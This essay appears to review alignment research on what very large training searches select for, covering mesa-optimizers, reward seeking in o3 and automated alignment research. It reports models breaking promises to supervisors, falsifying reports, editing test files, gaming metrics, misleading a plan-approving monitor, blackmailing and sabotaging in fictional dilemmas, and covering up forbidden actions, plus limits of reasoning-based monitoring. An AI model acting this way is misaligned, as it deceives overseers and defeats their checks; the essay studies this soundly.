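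These results show that the second premise is too strong if "safe" means avoiding some well-defined dangers. They also support unbounded analysis as a method, because each design removes an incentive that researchers had identified by studying AIXI. But both agents still maximize a reward that people provide, so neither solves the diamond problem.

### Formal theory and practical systems

Soares compares the missing theory to probability theory. In the 1970s, programmers built expert systems from large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others later found a formal way to reason with probabilities that replaced many of those rules, though the earlier programmers could have said that the world was too messy for exact methods. Soares thinks alignment lacks similar tools.

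Jacob Cannell replied in a comment on the post that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Neural networks replaced far more expert systems, and their developers relied on approximation and experiment. Cannell proposed making AI safe in the same way, by testing many childlike systems, keeping the safest designs and testing again as they became more capable. AI has since developed largely as Cannell described, at least in its capabilities.

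Soares gave an example of what testing can miss. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test but would have failed anywhere else. A simulation of the board that left out radio waves would not have revealed this possibility.

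Paul Christiano, who later helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, argued in 2016 for working directly on existing techniques. If developers can build advanced AI by scaling up known methods, without a deeper theory of intelligence, then researchers should try to align those methods. They can start experimenting now, and even a failure would be informative. This argument is compatible with Soares's third premise. Anyone can write down a program that trains a large network on human feedback, so in one sense a version for unlimited computing power already exists. But nobody knows whether its output would be safe, and experiments with weaker systems can only partly answer that.

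Defenders of idealized models can reasonably reply that a failure in ideal reasoning is a reason for caution as real systems become more careful and open-minded. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes this argument about agents that must stay close to a prediction of human behavior. It finds problems when the predictor uses Solomonoff's ideal method, which it describes as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, though it admits that no real system works this way. The argument works better for failures caused by good reasoning, such as seizing the reward, than for puzzles that depend on having one exact model of the universe.

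Some difficulties remain however much computing power the machine has, because people have to communicate what they want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers a person and a machine that exchange messages until their estimates of an outcome's value are probably close. Both have unlimited computing power but start with different beliefs. The number of messages that Nayebi's method may need grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, and a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible situations. Aaronson showed earlier that if both sides start with the same beliefs, the number of messages doesn't depend on the number of situations.

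### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Language models start out with much of what people believe, because they learn from human writing. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this had made one part of alignment easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 could usually tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said.

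Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from stating them openly. A machine that understands them might lie or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgments when asked. A later model that could also interpret images might therefore serve as a function that takes an outcome and returns its value. MIRI's researchers had described writing such a function as a hard problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares called it "pretty realistic" that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

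The usual answer is that getting a machine to care about its makers' intentions was always harder than getting it to understand them. Soares has said that most of the problem is getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen target at all, rather than choosing the target. MIRI's technical agenda gave the example of contraception. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't give them a reason to avoid contraceptives. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions without being motivated to follow them.

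Barnett has the stronger historical argument, since the passages he quotes treat both parts as difficult. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. But the contraception example shows that MIRI had already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it.

A language model's judgment also doesn't solve the diamond problem by itself. The model judges a description or a picture, so a program that maximized the model's approval would have an incentive to supply false ones, just as AIXI would put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. Somebody would still need to make sure the description or picture matched the world.

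A year later, Barnett restated the point without the function. Around 2015, many people imagined that developers would give an AI system an explicit goal, which it would pursue to a literal extreme. Language models usually follow the intention behind an instruction, even though nobody has written that intention down as a formula. This is good evidence that the old picture describes current systems poorly. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one reply accepts that GPT-4 typically does what users intend, but argues that this could change in a system able to win more approval by deceiving the people who rate it. GPT-4's good behavior is weak evidence against that possibility if GPT-4 was not capable of such deception.

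## What a very large search would select for

Most of Kokotajlo's projects rely on a search that keeps whatever scores well. The score depends on what a candidate does, and candidates with different aims can behave identically. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues illustrate this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) with an agent that learns to find the door in training mazes where every door happens to be red.

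Suppose a search finds two programs that solve all the training mazes. One heads for the door, and the other heads for anything red.

| | Door program | Red program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,002 bits | 5,000 bits |
| Solved out of 1,000 training mazes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solved out of 100 new mazes with a blue door and a red chair | 100 | 0 |

A search for the shortest program would return the red program. Solomonoff's rule, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit, would give the red program four times the weight of the door program. The thousand mazes don't change this ratio, because both programs solved them all, and a faster computer doesn't change it either.

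More varied training could eliminate the red program, since one maze with a blue door is enough. If one training maze in 10,000 had a blue door, a run of 1,000 mazes would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a run of 100,000 would almost certainly include several. More compute therefore helps eliminate programs that rely on accidental patterns, provided it comes with enough varied data.

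But some patterns are part of the training method. No number of graded examples can rule out a program that aims only to get a high grade, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued about rewards. Whenever the grader makes a mistake that such a program can predict, the program scores higher than one that aims to do what its makers want.

### People as an example

Natural selection is a search that has already produced agents with aims of their own. It favored ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but people mostly plan for food, company, comfort and sex. Pursuing these aims used to lead to children, and MIRI's example of contraception shows that people kept pursuing them even when it no longer did. A search can therefore produce a very capable agent that doesn't pursue what the search rewarded.

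Hubinger and colleagues suggest why selection favored these substitutes. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes far less computation. Early humans also couldn't learn about DNA by observation, so their genes would have had to supply the whole concept. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with AI an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

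In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is a poor analogy for gradient training. Evolution shaped people's aims only indirectly. It selected genomes, which set up a brain's learning rules and built-in rewards, and each person then learned most of their aims. The human genome holds about six billion bits. If a brain has 10^15 synapses, that is about one bit for every 170,000 synapses, far too few to specify what a person will want. Gradient training adjusts every parameter of a network in response to what the network has just done, so Pope compares it to learning within a lifetime. People came to like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, and developers who don't want an AI to seek something can avoid rewarding it for that.

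This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for language models. It does not apply to Crystal Nights, the project that reruns evolution, because that search would also choose genomes. The animals that did best around the food-dispensing monoliths might grow up to enjoy reasoning, or they might only like the food.

Learning within a lifetime isn't completely reassuring either. Most people know that certain drugs would stimulate their brain's reward system more than anything else, and don't want to take them. Rewards can therefore shape people's aims without making them aim for reward itself. That may be good news, since people usually end up wanting things close to what was rewarding, but it also means that developers can't infer a system's aims from its reward function.

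### Programs that search

The second argument is about how a search could find an agent when nobody asked for one. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish programs that search for good plans from programs that just behave well. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for ways to do that. When a search finds a program that itself searches, they call that program a mesa-optimizer. The developers choose the outer search's objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-optimizer's objective, which only has to produce good results in training.

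Whether the outer search finds such a program depends on how varied the task is. In a simple model by Hubinger and colleagues, the outer search has P units of effort, and each unit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend them on preparing responses for N different situations, or on building a program that does x units of searching by itself in whatever situation it meets. If building that program takes f(x) units, the total effort that goes into each situation is

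(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that each unit of inner search takes 20 units to build.

| Number of situations | All effort on prepared responses | All effort on inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 |

Inner search is favored when there are more than 20 situations, and under these assumptions a larger P doesn't change that threshold. A trillion times more compute would therefore produce more programs of whichever kind the task already favored. Making the task more varied would change which kind that is. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, so it exaggerates how quickly prepared responses become useless.

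The limits on a program's length and running time also affect which program a search selects. Suppose the task is to get through one maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits and runs in about 1,000 steps. Suppose also that a general maze solver takes 600 bits and a million steps. A search for the shortest program returns the solver, which would work in any maze, even though the training contained only one. Levin's search, which multiplies 2^length by running time, still strongly favors the solver, because being a thousand times slower counts as only ten extra bits. The list is selected only under a strict limit on running time, such as 100,000 steps.

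A strict time limit therefore makes programs that search internally less likely. But it also makes any that are selected more likely to pursue a convenient substitute for the makers' objective, because that takes less time than working out what serves the objective itself, just as disliking pain takes less time than reasoning about descendants. Developers with a trillion times more compute would also have little reason to impose a strict limit. Language models can already do more computation before answering than they used to. A network performs a fixed amount of computation per token, but a model that reasons at length can write down intermediate results and use them later. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favor internal search.

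The search method also affects which program is found. Gradient training reaches a program only through small changes that mostly improve the score, so it may never assemble a planning algorithm if half of the algorithm is useless without the other half. An exhaustive search doesn't have this restriction, so the methods that need the most compute are also the most likely to return a strange program.

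### Counting possible goals

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that most inner objectives would be wrong. Only a few objectives match the intended one everywhere, but a great many match it in training and differ elsewhere. A search that picks from all the objectives that match in training will probably pick one that differs elsewhere.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For any set of training images, there are vastly more ways to label the training images correctly and new ones wrongly than to label both correctly. LeCun's 1989 network chose among ten digits, so by this reasoning it should have misread about 90% of new images, but it misread only 5%. Training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the training data, and Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals gives no evidence that AI systems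 will have bad ones.

Hubinger replied that the count should cover programs or settings of a network's parameters, which gives simple patterns more weight. Most of the weight then goes to rules that work on new images, as it should. This makes the method defensible, but whether bad goals predominate now depends on which goals are simple for a particular kind of network. The red program's two-bit advantage was an invented number, and nobody has measured the real one for a goal such as honesty. The counting argument shows that good results in training don't determine the goal, but it can't show how likely a bad goal is.

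### Agents inside a universal predictor

In 2016 Christiano made a stranger argument about Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor has no goals, but Christiano argued that some of the programs it consults might contain beings who do:

1. Some short programs describe simple laws of physics and calculate everything that happens under them.
2. In some of the resulting worlds, intelligent life evolves and gains control of its surroundings.
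3. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere rely on a universal predictor for important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They write a message in a place where a short program would look for its output. The message matches the data up to a decisive moment and then says whatever suits them.

The predictor counts the program that reads this message as one more hypothesis. That hypothesis could still get some weight, because an honest program that predicts the images from a particular webcam must describe the laws of physics and also specify which webcam, out of everything in the universe. The beings can narrow down the possible targets by concentrating on data that someone will use for an important decision.

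Suppose the laws of physics take the same number of bits in both cases and specifying the webcam takes 300. The beings' message takes 50 bits to locate, and because they divide their efforts among 2^200 targets, reaching this one takes another 200. Their hypothesis is 50 bits shorter, so the predictor gives it about 10^15 times the weight. Solomonoff's limit on total loss doesn't exclude this. When the message turns false, the predictor loses about 50 bits on that prediction and discards the hypothesis. The predictor's long-run record remains excellent, but a single wrong prediction may be enough if somebody acts on it.

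Much of this depends on guesses about the beings. They would have to care about other worlds, know enough about ours to choose a target, and agree on what to say. If many civilizations had conflicting aims, their efforts might also cancel out.

The more serious doubt is whether any of this applies to a real computer. Cotra's estimate for rerunning evolution is a million times larger than Kokotajlo's budget, and a program of this kind would have to simulate far more than evolution. If the predictor uses only Levin's penalty for slow programs, a running time of 10^41 steps counts as just 136 extra bits, and the honest program incurs a similar penalty because it also simulates a universe. A strict limit on running time would exclude both programs, leaving the predictor with rough, fast models of the webcam that are too small to simulate a civilization.

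The argument is therefore a reason to distrust an unlimited predictor as a standard of good reasoning. It isn't a forecast about language models, which don't consult every program. The nearest realistic danger is the one Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which a network learns to search for plans because planning improves its predictions.

### Models that side with the grader

All three arguments date from before anyone could test them on capable systems. Researchers can now test a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue the grade itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its makers didn't intend. A model seeks reward if it reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. A boat in a racing game that circles forever to collect points is reward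 hacking but not reward seeking, because it has no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward while behaving well, for example if it refrains from faking a test result only because a grader might notice.

Researchers can't tell from good behavior which models seek reward, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The documents never showed how an AI behaved. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. The users had to prefer the opposite style because a model that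 learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less over the run.

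Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
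|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that further training had improved it. Before it saw the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The difference between early and late versions also appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

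Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing software tests and that had learned to edit the test files instead. In one, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's independent impression was that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

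The o3 result comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own documents to work, had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents were unsuitable. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

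Other evidence suggests that o3 is not unique. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and the model earned less reward when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader. So the model made some use of that representation, but this doesn't show that it valued the grade more than the task.

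The late version of o3 may not value grades for their own sake either. It could be seeking them to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and the experiment can't distinguish the two motives. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that people often called this version "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and found that less worrying, but thinks the right interpretation is that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who considers reward seeking plausible should also take several related motives seriously, and that these motives carry different risks.

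### Why varied training might favor reward seeking

Biologists have a formula, the Price equation, for how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/average w

Here z is the trait and w is reproductive success, or reward for an AI. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of z and w tend to occur together. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The average success rate is 52% and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader rises by 0.016/0.52, or about three percentage points. Twenty such rounds would bring it to about 91%.

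Selection can favor a trait that occurs alongside success without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation by training a model on math problems and tracking patterns in its internal activity. Whether a pattern initially occurred alongside correct answers was associated with the direction in which it changed, but not with how much it changed. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself, which matters in real training because the network keeps changing.

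*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training with the same total compute favors strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since every training environment has a reward.

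A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants starts out a thousand times weaker than each trick for a particular environment. Each round strengthens the general habit by 1% and the trick for the current environment by 10%.

| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final strength of each trick | Final strength of the general habit |
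|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 190 million | 21 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 21 |

The general habit ends up equally strong in both cases because every round reinforces it. With 50 environments, no trick gets enough practice to match it. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a more careful toy model, where enough variety makes reward seeking dominant however rare it is at the start. The relationship between its initial rarity and the variety required is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

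The result depends on reward seeking carrying over from one environment to the next, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out. If a model has to learn separately what each grader rewards, reward seeking is no more general than any other trick that works in one environment. A general habit of understanding and following instructions would also carry over, and it would earn just as much where the graders are accurate. Training can't favor one of two habits that always earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that the motive behind a behavior may then depend on which ways of thinking were common in the model before reinforcement learning began. For a language model, that depends largely on its earlier training on text.

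It is hard to predict from compute alone what a much larger run would select for. The versions of o3 differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in network size, and nobody varied the range of tasks separately. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is about varying the tasks while compute stays the same. A trillion times more practice at one game might therefore produce nothing worse than an excellent player with some odd habits. OmegaStar, however, would practice on 30,000 games, and a score is one of the few things they all share.

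## What the answer means for alignment research

Alignment researchers' choice of which systems to study depends partly on whether today's methods will lead to advanced AI. People who disagree about compute and ideas therefore often disagree about alignment research, though most of their conclusions also depend on other premises.

### If known methods are enough

Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough to build transformative AI with 10^35 FLOP. If they are enough, a company could build it without understanding it, because training finds a program that scores well whether or not anyone knows how the program works. Alignment researchers would have the advantage of already having an early version of the method to experiment on, which was Christiano's reason for working on existing techniques.

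Even if enormous computing power would be enough to produce powerful AI, such AI may not arrive soon, because the date also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Lessons from today's models also may not hold for larger ones. For example, people supervise models partly by reading the reasoning they write before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern that this will stop working well. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

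In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a median person would reach the same way, but is still very worried about future systems.

### If an idea is missing

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way brains do, argues for this answer in detail in "Foom & Doom", a pair of posts from 2025. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence.) Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. People can learn anything from farming to rocketry with brains that evolved for neither, which Byrnes takes as evidence of a fairly simple and general learning method that nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes guesses that once a program using this method does something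 impressive, it would take at most 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, because computers are already fast enough.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to be harder to align than language models. Language models begin by imitating people, which Byrnes thinks accounts for much of their decent behavior. A brain-like AI would learn what to do mainly from rewards, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about people. Much of today's alignment work would not carry over, so Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion.

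The transformer gives a rough idea of how abrupt such a discovery could be. It was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 2017 training budgets, according to Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves. Suppose nobody had thought of it until 2025, and a company had meanwhile scaled LSTMs up to Grok 4's budget. Switching to transformers would then have multiplied the company's effective compute by about 7,000, according to the same curves. Effective compute takes nearly four years to grow that much, even at 10.7-fold a year. The calculation extends the curves far beyond the tested range, but it supports Byrnes on one point, that the same idea can cause a bigger jump if it arrives later, when computers are already enormous.

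It doesn't support the estimate of 30 person-years. Researchers spent years learning to train large transformers, and a new method might need similar work. Sutskever and Sutton also think today's models lack something important, but a person can agree with them without accepting Byrnes's view of how fast the rest would follow.

A missing idea does not guarantee more time either, because somebody could find it next month. If it led to a different design, alignment findings about transformer internals might be useless, but methods for testing a system or limiting its network access should be easier to reuse.

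Byrnes's distinction between imitation and reward is also less clear now. Developers train the strongest language models heavily with reinforcement learning, and later versions of o3 acted more on what they believed their grader would reward than earlier versions did. If learning from rewards is the dangerous part, some of Byrnes's warning applies to current systems, and researchers can study the problem in them.

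### If compute can find the idea

Automated research would weaken the contrast between the first two answers, since a company with enough compute could search for whatever was missing. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen also cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

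The same systems could work on alignment. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes this as the AI companies' main alignment strategy. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that the strategy is appealing because the problem may need a lot of labor quickly, and "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them". Carlsmith sets a milestone he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is to automate alignment research safely before anyone has solved alignment for much stronger systems. The idea came from Jan Leike of Anthropic.

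Even if both kinds of research speed up, alignment could fall further behind. frmsaul distinguishes "number-go-up tasks", in which anyone can measure success, from work such as deciding which numbers matter or whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. Let s be the share of the work that a program can score, and suppose that AI agents do this share ten times faster while people do the rest at the usual pace. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

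1/(s/10 + 1 − s)

Capability research speeds up 5.3-fold if programs can score 90% of it, while alignment research speeds up 1.8-fold if they can score only half of it. These shares are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, but researchers have measured how well AI does on each kind of alignment work.

### Alignment problems with a score

People may eventually have to train systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one, and they score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

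(trained strong model − weak model)/(strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong one would get 80% with correct training data, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for such methods by proposing ideas and running their own experiments. The agents recovered 97% of the gap on a chat dataset after 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

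*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment problems, including deception, flattery and exploiting flaws in a goal. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agent could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests).

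The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes neglecting any one benchmark. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the audits, where another AI invents conversations to provoke the bad behavior. They did not carry over when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so it mattered that people had chosen a variety of tests.

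Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to write proposals, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. But the people could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If 150 equally good methods each took a 200-question test with an expected score of 50%, the highest score would be about 59% by luck alone.

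Some agents exploited this noise. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

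The check on general ability missed any drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, so some of the added safety probably came with a loss of usefulness.

In a test closer to what a company would need, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used those same audits to choose its data, so the comparison doesn't show how the two models would differ elsewhere.

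These results are good evidence that more compute can improve alignment when a good set of tests exists. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the agents can't work on a failure until someone has written a test for it, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work.

### Research that is hard to judge

Researchers can test how often a model gives in to a harmful request, but they have no comparable test of whether a plan to supervise a superintelligent system would work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce safety cases (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use) that are convincing but wrong. This could happen even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work, because reviewers can also miss honest mistakes.

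Supervisors sometimes miss problems even in small projects where the results are scored. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that one agent spent some of its time gaming the metric. Only a later look at the logs revealed the gaming.

Judging proposals is one part of research that has no automatic score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals, each answering a question. Four researchers rated each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test includes only pairs of proposals rated at least two points apart, where the researchers felt strongly about their ratings. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

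Claude Fable 5 was the model that scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. The human figure is also uncertain. A stricter calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

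Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably. The results give little sign that this kind of judgment improves with general ability. On research with a score, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn found rapid improvement, and the best model used compute more efficiently than their experts.

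Another way to measure judgment is to compare a model's ideas with later research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did as well as human research communities at choosing broad directions but much worse at choosing concrete approaches. This test rewards a model for agreeing with the field, so it would give a low score to a good idea that everyone else had missed.

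In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith proposes a way around the difficulty. Automated researchers could first work on experiments that people can evaluate. Many of these could be about evaluation, such as how to detect deception or help people check work they don't fully understand. Better evaluation methods would then let people trust AI with harder questions. This order is sensible, but it depends on the new methods being reliable for research that is harder to judge than the examples people tested them on.

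### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't test every situation, so alignment training has to affect behavior in situations it didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can get its way by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of the tests. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the researchers think that in these unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

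Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well. In other versions of the training, they added reasons for the good behavior or used a different kind of example.

| Training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
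| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

More data helped, but the kind of example mattered more. The advice data, in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, was quite different from the tests, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled them. Claude had also rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. So some extra computation on each example helped, but it depended on a document in which people had already described good behavior.

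A model might also score well because it has learned to recognize the tests, which is more likely if it was trained on similar dilemmas. In separate audits, that training did not reduce misbehavior, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

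The effects of training on documents can also carry over to different situations. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary conversations. The benefit of the constitution texts lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

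In December 2026, seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's account is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the best of many attempts, on older and smaller models. The first attempt it describes generalized poorly. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that training can generalize far, but Lindsey's remark suggests that Anthropic can't yet make that happen reliably.

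Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found one reason why the results vary. They trained models on documents about the values an AI should have, then gave them alignment training. Two models trained on different documents learned different values from identical alignment training. The training examples were consistent with both sets of values, just as the mazes with red doors were consistent with both programs, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have removed the difference.
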